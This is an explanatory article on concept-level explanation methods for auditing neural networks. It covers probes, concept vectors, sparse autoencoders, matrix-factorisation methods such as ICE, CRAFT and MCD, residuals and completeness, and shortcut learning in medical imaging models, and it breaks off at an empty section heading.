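# Auditing deep models with concept-level explanations: coverage, faithfulness and grounds for trust

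## What is a concept-level explanation, and when does it cover a model's reasoning?

A concept-level explanation describes what a neural network computes in terms of properties that a person would recognise in the input, such as a wheel, a striped texture, the type of scanner that took a medical image, or the sex of the patient. Researchers apply these explanations to image classifiers, medical models and language models to find out why a model gives its answers, to look for faults before it goes into service, and sometimes to learn about the data. "Concept" is a broad term, and the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition that includes "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea".

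Older explanation techniques mostly score the raw input. For an image classifier, the usual result is a saliency map, which colours each pixel of one picture by how much it mattered. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but not what it detects there. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures whose maps highlight the ears, one more brightly than the other. The maps don't establish how much ears matter for the prediction "cat". To judge that, someone has to look through many pictures and form an impression, and people who do this tend to find what they expected.

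### A network in two parts

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and passes on another. Concept-level methods begin by splitting this chain in two, so that the network can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)). The layers before the split, h, turn the input x into an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. The layers after it, g, turn that list into a prediction. Analysts look for concepts in the internal representation.

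The analyst chooses where to split the network into layers that produce a representation and layers that use it. One network therefore has many internal representations, and a finding at one layer may not hold at the next.

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, examined the representation near the end of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, for a photograph that the network had labelled "police van". They split the representation into parts and inspected the test images in which each part was strongest. From those images, they guessed that five of the parts stood for windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tires. A sixth part held whatever the other five did not account for, and it covered mainly the background. The two livery parts contributed most to the "police van" score. The blue lights, tires and building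 also raised the score, while the sixth part lowered it. An auditor would want to know more about the building's contribution.

Take the livery. It could sit in the representation in several ways.

The simplest is a single neuron, one number in the list that is high when police markings are in the picture and low when they are not. Early methods looked for such neurons, but *FastCAV* (2025) cites findings that many neurons respond to more than one concept and that networks also spread a concept over several neurons. In that case, the concept of police markings is a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights on the neurons (for example, a large weight on one, a small weight on another and a negative weight on a third). The concept is strong in a picture whose representation extends far in that direction.

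Liveries also differ. Some vans have chequers, some a plain stripe and some only lettering, and a single direction can capture little of that variety. A subspace can capture more because it combines several directions into one concept, which is why Vielhaben and colleagues chose subspaces. Finally, livery could be a dictionary feature, which is a direction that an algorithm learns together with many others, under the constraint that only a few of them are needed to rebuild the representation of any one picture.

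These concepts share a common form. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) treats them all as "virtual neurons", which are rules that take the internal representation and return one number for how strongly the concept is present.

### Three tools for finding concepts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to read a concept from the representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it. The analyst runs labelled pictures through h, records the lists of numbers it produces, and trains the probe on them to tell vans with livery from vans without. If the probe does well on new pictures, the representation contains information about whether a van has livery.

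A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's activation space, found in a similar way. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for examples of a concept, such as stripes, from those for random pictures. They take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the CAV, then calculate whether a small step along it raises the network's score for "zebra".

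A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to express a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this design suits collections of pictures or texts that may contain a great many concepts, while any single item contains only a few. The SAE learns its features without concept labels, and a person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

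### What an explanation is about, and where its concepts come from

An explanation can cover one decision or the model's behavior over many inputs. "This photograph scored as a police van mainly because of its livery" explains one decision, while "livery matters more than blue lights for police vans in general" describes behavior over many inputs. A patient who wants to know why a classifier flagged her mole needs the first kind. A hospital choosing a classifier needs the second, which it cannot safely infer from explanations of single cases, because correct explanations for two inputs of the same class may contradict each other.

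Concepts can come from the user or from the model. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the user supplies them through examples, and in some of their experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. In the police-van study, the concept of van livery came from the model and was named afterwards. When users supply the concepts, they can't test for one they haven't thought of. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful here because they list candidate concepts that the researcher could not have specified beforehand.

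Neither route guarantees that the name fits the concept. The name of a discovered concept is a guess based on a few striking examples. A supplied concept has a name from the start, but the direction the classifier learns may also represent something else. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three best matches were pinstripes, apparently because the direction had also picked up suits and ties.

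Analysts also distinguish explanations added after training (post-hoc, in the literature) from concepts built into the model. The standard built-in design is the concept bottleneck model, which first scores a list of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "green wings" for a bird classifier, and then predicts the species. In the strict version, coverage is nearly guaranteed because the prediction depends only on those scores. Looser versions pass on several numbers for each concept, and those numbers can carry predictive information beyond the concept's presence (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*). But an auditor usually faces a finished model that someone else trained for accuracy. Probes and CAVs are popular largely because they work on such a model without retraining it or needing its original training data.

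### Four things that "covers the reasoning" can mean

An analyst who claims that a list of concepts covers a model's reasoning on some set of inputs could mean at least four things. Kůr and colleagues define the first three as separate quantities, which they call model completeness, fidelity and attribution completeness. The fourth, which is what most people mean by faithfulness, is that the explanation agrees with what the model actually computes.

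- The concepts hold enough information to recover the model's output by some rule or other. The time stamp on a commuter's bus ticket is enough to work out whether she got to work late, even if nobody at the office ever sees the ticket.
- The model gives the same output when the analyst rebuilds its internal representation from the concepts alone and runs the rest of the network on the rebuilt version. A telephone line carries only part of a voice, and the friend at the other end still gives the answer she would have given in person.
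- The contributions that the explanation assigns to the concepts, plus a fixed baseline, add up to the prediction. The dishes on a restaurant bill and the cover charge make up the total.
- The model causally uses the concepts, so that changing one of them inside the model changes the output. Somebody who wants to know whether a switch controls the hall light flips it and looks.

If the model gives the same output on the rebuilt representation, the concepts must hold enough information to recover that output, since rebuilding the representation and running the rest of the model on it is one way to recover it. The reverse does not follow, because the concepts may hold the information in a form that some other rule could turn into that output but the rest of this network could not.

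A reader can't tell how much the named concepts leave out just from the fact that the contributions add up to the network's score. In the police-van example the contributions sum exactly to the score (apart from a constant), but one of them is the leftover part. Vielhaben and colleagues had set the number of concepts so that the named ones reached a completeness score of one half, on a measure derived from the weights of the final layer, but the sum would have been just as exact at one tenth.

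Good reconstruction doesn't show that a model uses a concept. A representation can contain a concept that the later layers don't use, and an SAE trained to reconstruct that representation will still give the concept a feature. That feature will look convincing when someone inspects the images that activate it most strongly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, in vision models, a coherent set of example images may not show that a feature influences what the model does.

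None of the four readings concerns whether people understand the concepts correctly. Li and colleagues call that property readability and measure it separately from faithfulness, and Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to what the concepts mean. A list could pass every test above and still use the label "livery" for what is really the colour of the road.

### Encoded and used

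A model may not use every concept its representations contain. A concept is encoded if an analyst can read it from the representation, and used if changing it changes the output. A probe tests whether a concept is encoded.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* that a model can encode a concept without relying on it. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions. For one model, they pasted an artificial microscope lens into 40 per cent of the melanoma pictures, so that the lens became a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the model is meant to rely on. A second, clean model never saw the lens in training, so it cannot have learned to rely on it. They then showed both models the same test pictures, some with the lens. The early layers of both models encoded the lens, as early layers register most of what is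 in a picture. In the clean model the lens faded out from the fourth layer before the output onwards, while in the other it kept a large share of the representation all the way to the prediction.

An auditor who had probed only an early layer would have found that both models represented the lens. It would have been wrong to conclude that both used it as a shortcut, because the clean model represented the lens without relying on it.

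*Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes can score highly on properties that a language model does not need for its task. A model may also encode a concept in a way that a simple classifier cannot read, so a low probe score does not show that the concept is absent.

### What an audit is

An audit involves a claim about a model, a procedure for testing the claim, and someone who relies on the result. For example, earlier research found that skin-cancer classifiers can rely on surgical skin markings or sticking plasters instead of the lesion. A developer might claim that its own classifier does not. To test this, an auditor would need an auditing dataset of held-out pictures labelled for plasters, markings and rulers, and a method that measures how far the model relies on each. A hospital could then use the result to decide whether to buy the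 model.

An audit must meet a higher standard than an ordinary research finding because the hospital relying on the result cannot check the work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to be audited by people who have access to non-public information and whose conclusions outsiders can trust. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from tests of one component, so on their view a concept-level audit of a single classifier could only be one piece of evidence about the product around it.

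In practice, the term "audit" is used more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how AI components work together in larger systems and found that most had no external, independent auditor, which made them closer to evaluations than to audits in the formal sense. The same is true of most technical work on concepts. Rane and colleagues speak of auditing, but in the skin-lesion experiment they trained the models and planted the shortcut themselves. Knowing the right answer helped them test their method, but an auditor does not know which shortcuts a model has learned and may not have a label for the one that matters.

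The sense of coverage an audit has to establish depends on how the claim is worded. A successful probe is enough to refute "The representation contains no trace of the patient's sex", because that claim is about encoding. "The model does not rely on the patient's sex" is a claim about use, so it can be true even when any competent probe can recover the patient's sex from the model.

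## Why is a partial explanation not enough for an audit?

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model uses a concept. Suppose each scanner in a hospital prints a label in the corner of its X-rays. The auditor blanks out the label, leaves the rest alone, and the model's diagnosis changes. If blanking out other patches of the same size has no such effect, the model uses the label. This finding would hold even if the explanation that led the auditor to the label covered only a tenth of what the model computes.

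The claim that the model does not use the patient's sex is much larger, because it covers everything the model does. An explanation that lists twelve concepts, none of them sex, supports this claim only if sex cannot affect the output in any other way. It could still do so through the residual, the part of the prediction that no listed concept accounts for.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much room the residual leaves. Suppose that an explanation splits a model's risk score, which runs from 0 to 1, into two parts:

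score = contributions of the named concepts + residual

If two patients differ only in sex and their named contributions are identical, any difference between their scores must come from the residual. If the residual never moves a score by more than 0.01 in either direction, the two scores can differ by at most 0.02, and the auditor can report that sex has almost no effect on the scores of patients like these. But with the same list of concepts, the residual could instead move a score by up to 0.2 in either direction. The scores could then differ by 0.4, enough to turn "healthy" into "refer to a specialist".

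To claim that a model does not rely on something, an auditor needs a limit on what the explanation leaves out, but not a perfect explanation. Methods that score concepts one at a time provide no such limit. Rane and colleagues give the example of a brain-disease model for which sex, age and income all score highly. The model may still rely on a genuine sign of disease that nobody listed, and an auditor couldn't tell from the three scores.

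### What an average can hide

It also matters which decisions the explanation misses. Suppose a model has read 10,000 scans from several hospitals, and an explanation reproduces 9,700 of its decisions. The 300 it misses are the decisions on all the scans from one hospital. Coverage is 97 per cent overall but zero at that hospital. If the model relies on the patient's sex there and nowhere else, the explanation will not show this.

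Spot checks could easily overlook the problem. If the auditor draws 50 scans at random, there is a 22 per cent chance that none comes from the affected hospital. Otherwise, the most likely result is one or two misses, which look like noise. Breaking the results down by hospital would expose the pattern, but the auditor would have to know which hospital each scan came from and think to sort by it.

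Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a real case of this kind, though it concerns a model's accuracy rather than the coverage of an explanation. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays of people without COVID-19, all from the US National Institutes of Health, with 535 from a public collection that included COVID-19 patients. They trained a classifier on the representations of PubMedCLIP, an existing medical image model. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, weighting infected and uninfected people equally. It classified all the Institutes' scans correctly, but on the public collection its accuracy was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the uninfected people as having COVID-19. They traced the fault to PubMedCLIP, which treated scans as similar because they had similar written annotations.

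### Why reading many heatmaps does not help

Vielhaben and colleagues argue against asking anyone to infer a model's general behavior from heatmaps for hundreds of single decisions, partly because of confirmation bias and partly because nothing checks the pattern a reader sees against what the model computes. A radiologist who expects a model to look at the lungs will notice the maps that highlight the lungs and may dismiss a bright patch in the corner as a quirk.

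A heatmap can highlight the right part of an image and still leave much of the prediction unexplained. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which one photograph of a dog produces essentially the same heatmap for the class "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

In the best-known case of heatmaps exposing a fault, they also hid one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45 and 81.60 per cent respectively.

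The network's heatmaps for horses highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him.

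That proved that the older classifier used the tag. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network, but the network had a shortcut of its own. It needed square inputs, so the team had padded the edges of each photograph, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to treat that padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. They found the shortcut only when they had a computer group the heatmaps by similarity across the whole dataset, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

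### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

In 2020 several groups reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such systems learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. As in the published studies, the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, even in the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

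DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset were almost perfect on new images from the same sources, with an AUC above 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) When they tested each group of networks on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other.

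Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, image edges and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. To check whether the networks used those letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's image. The uninfected patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had far less effect. The reverse swap lowered the infected patient's score but left it above 98 per cent, so the letters were only part of what the network relied on. They concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

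Some of these faults came from how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Even careful curation doesn't remove every shortcut, because a model can use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another.

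Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, tested for this with a tool that adds a single disease finding to a real X-ray and keeps the rest of the anatomy. They added one of six findings to X-rays that had none, and ran four existing models on the images before and after. In every model, the added finding also changed the scores for other findings. Fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the score for a hernia. Ark+ depended least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its ranking of the images by 20 to 58 percentiles, depending on the finding being scored.

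The editing tool may have caused part of this effect. Radiologists who checked the edited images saw an enlarged heart in at least a third of those whose prompts had asked for something else, so a model that gave these images a higher heart score may have been right. This explains the hernia scores less well, since most edited images contained no medically unrelated additions. An auditor who checked only for scanner labels, lettering and patient demographics would have missed the problem, because a lung mass is something these models are supposed to detect.

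### Would testing behaviour be enough?

Cooke and colleagues found the fault mainly by changing inputs and recording outputs. If that works, an auditor could arguably do without explanations of a model's internals, because patients are affected by what the model does, which can be tested directly.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum have black-box access, meaning they can put any query to a system and see its answer. Evidence from a query definitely comes from the system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive, and an explanation can itself be wrong. The same test works on models of different designs and remains usable after the developer changes how it trains them. Black-box access also costs less, protects trade secrets, and lets the auditor try hypothetical cases before release. They also suggest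 treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, with a presumption and an acceptable error rate fixed in advance.

A behavioural test is often all an auditor needs to support a claim of presence, or a narrow claim about a known input. If a loan model takes the applicant's sex as a field on a form, the auditor can change the field and see whether the decision changes. Broad claims of absence are harder to support because a behavioural test covers only the changes someone thought to make. Anyone could have cut the source tag out of the horse pictures, but the benchmark was in use for almost a decade before anyone knew there was a reason to. The letter swap on the COVID-19 images was also a behavioural test, and the researchers chose it because of their heatmaps.

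Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal that it relies on a shortcut even when the auditor doesn't suspect a particular one, as it did with the COVID-19 models. But the test misses any shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at hospitals they had not trained on. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relied on sex would do well at both.

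A model can also pass its tests and then fail after a harmless-looking change. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects that performed well on a standard benchmark. Their explanation showed that it relied partly on very fine image detail unrelated to the defects. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smooths away that detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

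Cen and Alur themselves say that black-box access is not always sufficient, and that it can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take the stronger position stated in the title of their paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The medical cases suggest that auditors can use explanations to decide what to test, then use behavioural tests to establish whether their suspicions are right. But an explanation can only show them what to test in the computation it covers.

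### Should the model be interpretable from the start?

Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, rather than trying to explain finished models. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, she argues, because if it matched the original exactly, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a user who can't tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong has no reason to trust it in any particular case.

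Rudin argues that matching a model's outputs isn't enough, since an imitation may reach the same answers by different means. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. She adds that courts gain little from the tool's complexity. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well.

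Her argument applies to the 9,700 decisions. As long as nobody knows which hospitals the 300 misses came from, they cast doubt on the explanation at every hospital. Once the auditor finds that they all came from one hospital, the auditor can still use the explanation as evidence about the others and decline to give a verdict on that one.

The COMPAS problem is most serious when the explanation comes from a separate model that imitates the original. A concept decomposition starts from the original model's own representation, so it is less likely to include a factor that is absent from that model. It can still include a concept that the model encodes but doesn't use, so the auditor also has to test whether the model uses each concept.

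Replacing the model is often better when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as in the COMPAS case. A buyer in that position should ask the developer what the complex model adds. Rudin claims less for images, where she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and says that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Looser concept bottleneck models also need a coverage check.

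An auditor can recommend replacing a model, but usually still has to judge the one the hospital already has. An imperfect explanation is good enough for finding faults, since heatmaps exposed the source tag even though they had missed the aeroplane shortcut. Rudin's objection is strongest when someone uses an explanation to declare a model free of a fault. The auditor then has to know how much the explanation leaves out, and for which patients.

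## How is a prediction divided among concepts?

To find out how much an explanation leaves out, an auditor has to know how it divides the model's score among concepts. The division is easiest to follow at the end of the network. In many image classifiers, the last stage is linear. It multiplies each number in the network's final representation by a fixed weight for the class, then sums the results and a constant (the bias). The total is the class's raw score, or logit.

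Suppose a toy network's final representation has three numbers. For the class "police van", the weights are 3, 4 and 1, and the bias is zero. A picture with the representation (2, 1, 0.5) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 10.5. If an analyst has found that the first number measures livery and the second measures blue lights, but nobody knows what the third measures, then livery contributes 6 points, blue lights contribute 4, and the third number leaves a residual of 0.5.

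In real networks, a concept seldom corresponds to a single number in the representation. The final representation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, and the analyst first has to find the directions or subspaces that represent concepts.

### Factoring the representation

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, finds concept directions by factoring a large table of numbers. According to Kůr and colleagues, the user picks a class, supplies pictures of it and chooses how many concepts to look for. Just before its final stage, ResNet-50 represents each picture as a grid of 49 locations, with 2,048 numbers for each location. ICE stacks these numbers into one table with a row for each location in each picture, so 100 pictures give 4,900 rows.

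ICE then looks for a short list of directions, say ten, from which it can roughly rebuild every row:

row ≈ amount 1 × direction 1 + … + amount 10 × direction 10

Non-negative matrix factorisation chooses the directions and amounts that minimise the total squared error, and allows no negative numbers in either. The constraint suits the data because the layer outputs only zeros and positive numbers. It also makes the result easier to read, since a picture can't contain a negative amount of a concept such as "wheel", and concepts can add to each other but never cancel out.

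To explain a new picture, ICE keeps the directions fixed, finds the amounts that best rebuild that picture's rows, and averages each amount over the 49 locations. It then multiplies each concept's direction by the classifier's weights to get the number of points one unit of the concept adds to the class score. A concept's contribution is its average amount times its points per unit. The classifier's weights can be negative, so a concept can lower the class score.

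The contributions and the bias add up to the score of the rebuilt representation, which can differ from the score of the original. If ICE had found only livery and blue lights in the toy network, it would rebuild (2, 1, 0.5) as (2, 1, 0). The contributions would add up to 10, while the network's real score is 10.5. The list of contributions doesn't show the missing half point, so the analyst has to compare the two totals to notice it.

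*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, applies the same kind of factorisation to crops of pictures instead of grid locations. An older method, ACE, cut objects out and filled the space around them with a neutral colour, which can itself affect the network. Crops avoid this problem, and developers often train modern networks on them. CRAFT also selects pictures by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, so that the explanation includes the network's mistakes.

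In one such mistake, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the label mainly to two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people who clear snow from their driveways tend to wear ski pants.

When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can split it into narrower concepts by taking the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factoring them again at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged those narrower concepts. The researchers showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original concept or with the narrower one. In both groups, about three quarters of the answers favoured the narrower one.

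CRAFT differs most from ICE in how it scores a concept's importance. Where ICE multiplies by the classifier's weights, CRAFT scales each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the representation, and runs the rest of the network on it. It repeats this many times. A concept's importance is its Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others.

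Sobol indices work at any layer, but they divide up the variation in the score rather than the score itself. In the toy example, livery and blue lights contribute 6 and 4 points, or 60 and 40 per cent of the 10 points that the two concepts explain. Their Sobol indices are 69 and 31 per cent, because variation grows with the square of the contribution. The index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the score by 6 points would have the same index as one that raises it by 6. When concepts interact, the interaction is counted in each concept's index, so the indices can add up to more than 100 per cent.

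They can still be useful to someone looking for a fault. Fel and colleagues had people study a network's predictions with an explanation, then guess its predictions for new pictures. In one task, the network used a bias in its data to tell huskies from wolves. By the third session, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations guessed correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for people with no explanation and 84.1 per cent for those with the best of six heatmap methods. But in a task about why a network confused two species of fox, people with CRAFT's explanations did worse than people with none (49.4 against 58.8 per cent).

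### A part for everything else

MCD (multi-dimensional concept discovery), the method behind the police-van example, closes the gap between the sum and the real score. Like ICE, it starts from the list of numbers that describes each grid location. To group these lists, Vielhaben and colleagues try to write each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Lists that can be built from one another probably lie in the same subspace, so MCD puts them in one cluster even if they are far apart.

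For each cluster, MCD finds the main directions in which its members lie and keeps as many as it estimates the cluster needs. These directions span the concept's subspace. MCD finally adds a residual, the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts.

As long as the concept subspaces don't overlap, there is now exactly one way to split a representation into a part for each concept and a residual. Since the last stage is linear, the score splits in the same way:

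logit − bias = (part 1 · w) + (part 2 · w) + … + (residual · w)

Here w is the list of class weights, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. No step uses an approximation or a second model.

MCD also measures how strongly a concept is present in a picture, separately from what it contributes to the score. Presence is the length of the concept's part before the weights are applied. A concept can be clearly present but leave the score unchanged or lower it. In the police-van photograph, the residual was slightly active even though it lowered the score.

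A concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are on the list. In the toy picture (2, 1, 0.5), the analyst could replace "blue lights" with a broader concept, "emergency markings", whose direction is (1, 1, 0). The picture would then consist of one unit of livery, one unit of emergency markings and the same residual as before. Livery would contribute 3 points, half as many as before, and emergency markings would contribute 7. The total would still be 10.5, and nothing in the network would have changed.

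This cannot happen if all the concepts are at right angles. But when Vielhaben and colleagues imposed that condition, the method no longer separated related concepts. For a golden retriever, it didn't distinguish the dog's head from its fur, and one concept accounted for nearly all the named contribution. They argue that nothing in training makes a network store related concepts at right angles. An auditor who reports "livery contributed 6 points" should therefore also report the list of concepts used to calculate that figure.

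MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to score one half on the MCD paper's measure of completeness, while a method that allowed only single directions at right angles to each other needed 147. However, an average MCD concept had 44 dimensions, so a concept that an analyst has labelled "livery" could still contain a lot of variety.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The toy network shows how little an exact sum can mean. Keep the original two concepts and compare two pictures:

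| Picture | Representation | Livery | Blue lights | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0.5) | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |

Both sums are exact. The two named concepts explain almost the whole score for picture A, but 88 per cent of the score for picture B comes from the residual, so the network called B a police van mostly for reasons that nobody has identified.

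MCD's sum is exact for any choice of concepts because the residual counts as one of the parts. If the analyst had named only the third number and left the first two in the residual, picture A would give 0.5 + 10, which is still 10.5. Even randomly drawn directions would give an exact sum, so exactness is not evidence of how much anyone has understood about the prediction.

Kůr and colleagues explain in their analysis of MCD that the sum is exact because the concepts and the residual together rebuild the representation perfectly. Without the residual, MCD's total could differ from the network's score, as ICE's can. For picture B, an ICE explanation with the same two directions would add up to 0.7, while the network's score is 5.7. The named concepts leave out the same 5 points in both methods, which appear as a mismatch between the two totals in ICE and as the residual's contribution in MCD.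 An auditor can find them with either method, provided the report gives the residual's contribution or the mismatch for each decision.

Percentages can mislead here because parts of the score can be negative. In the police-van photograph, the residual lowered the score, so the named concepts added up to more than the total (leaving aside the bias). If the named concepts supplied 110 per cent of a score, something unnamed would be lowering it, so the explanation would not cover everything.

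### Making the parts readable

Even a small residual is little help if nobody can tell what the concepts are. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) changes how MCD finds its concepts. Its method, HU-MCD, first uses an existing tool, the Segment Anything Model, to cut a picture into regions such as a wheel, a window or a patch of road. It then passes each region through the classifier separately, discarding values from outside the region at nearly every layer so that the network doesn't react to an artificial grey background. Finally, it clusters the regions and builds subspaces and a residual as MCD does.

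To test whether people could recognise the concepts, the researchers showed 41 participants a picture with one region highlighted, alongside five concepts from the same class, each shown as a set of example images. Participants had to pick the concept that the region belonged to. They were right 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 per cent with ACE and 31 per cent with the original MCD. Random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

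People could often recognise MCD's concepts one at a time, but the concepts within a class looked too similar to tell apart. An auditor might therefore name each of five MCD concepts sensibly and still be unable to say which of them a new picture contains. One of HU-MCD's concepts for a species of frog was human hands, a possible shortcut that presumably arose because people often hold frogs when they photograph them.

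Vielhaben and colleagues had deliberately left out anything that pushes concepts towards human categories, warning that this could make a model look more interpretable than it is. The Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people had approved or drawn, so it tends to find things that people would also pick out. But networks can rely on features that have no outline. The defect detector that Kauffmann and colleagues examined relied partly on very fine image detail. A region-based method might leave such a feature in the residual, or mix it into the concept for whatever object it overlapped.

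That makes the treatment of the residual more important. When Grobrügge and colleagues tested their importance scores, they excluded regions that matched the residual best, assuming these had little conceptual significance. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but an auditor who assumed the same about picture B would discard most of the evidence. Also, if HU-MCD scores a region by itself, the contributions add up to the network's logit for that region, but the logits of all the regions need not add up to the logit of the whole picture, because the layers before the last one are not linear.

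### Before the final layer

In these methods, the concepts' contributions add up exactly only if the network's final stage is linear, as it is in many networks, including ResNets and some vision transformers. They add up to the logit, not to the probability that users usually see, because the network calculates probabilities from the logits of all the classes with a nonlinear formula. "Livery supplied 60 per cent of the logit" therefore doesn't mean that livery supplied 60 per cent of a 0.9 probability. An auditor can still ask why the network preferred one class to another, because the difference between two logits is also linear and can be divided among concepts in the same way.

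Many interesting concepts are represented in earlier layers, with several nonlinear layers after them. Suppose a chest X-ray model has one value for fluid in the lungs and another for an enlarged heart. The remaining layers compute a score by adding the two values, subtracting 1, and replacing any negative result with 0. The score is 1 when both values are 1 and 0 when either is 0.

Two rules for dividing the score of 1 between fluid and the heart give different answers here, although they always agree in a linear stage. The first rule starts with neither concept and adds each one alone. The score stays at 0 each time, so neither concept gets credit. The second rule starts with both concepts and removes one at a time. The score falls from 1 to 0 each time, so each concept gets 1 point. The contributions add up to 0 under the first rule and 2 under the second, while the true score is 1.

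Kůr and colleagues measured this disagreement in a ResNet-50. They rebuilt its final representation from 50 concepts with a nonlinear network, so the path from concepts to score was no longer linear. The sum of the concepts' contributions typically differed from the rebuilt model's score by 2.4 points when the team added concepts one at a time, and by 4.5 points when it removed them one at a time. The error was practically zero for the four methods that rebuilt the representation linearly. These errors do not include any difference between the rebuilt model and the original.

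Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the later layers with a linear approximation around the picture being explained. The contributions would again add up exactly, but to the approximation's output. In the X-ray example, an approximation around the picture with both findings would count each finding as 1 point by itself, even though the model requires both.

### Putting concepts inside the network

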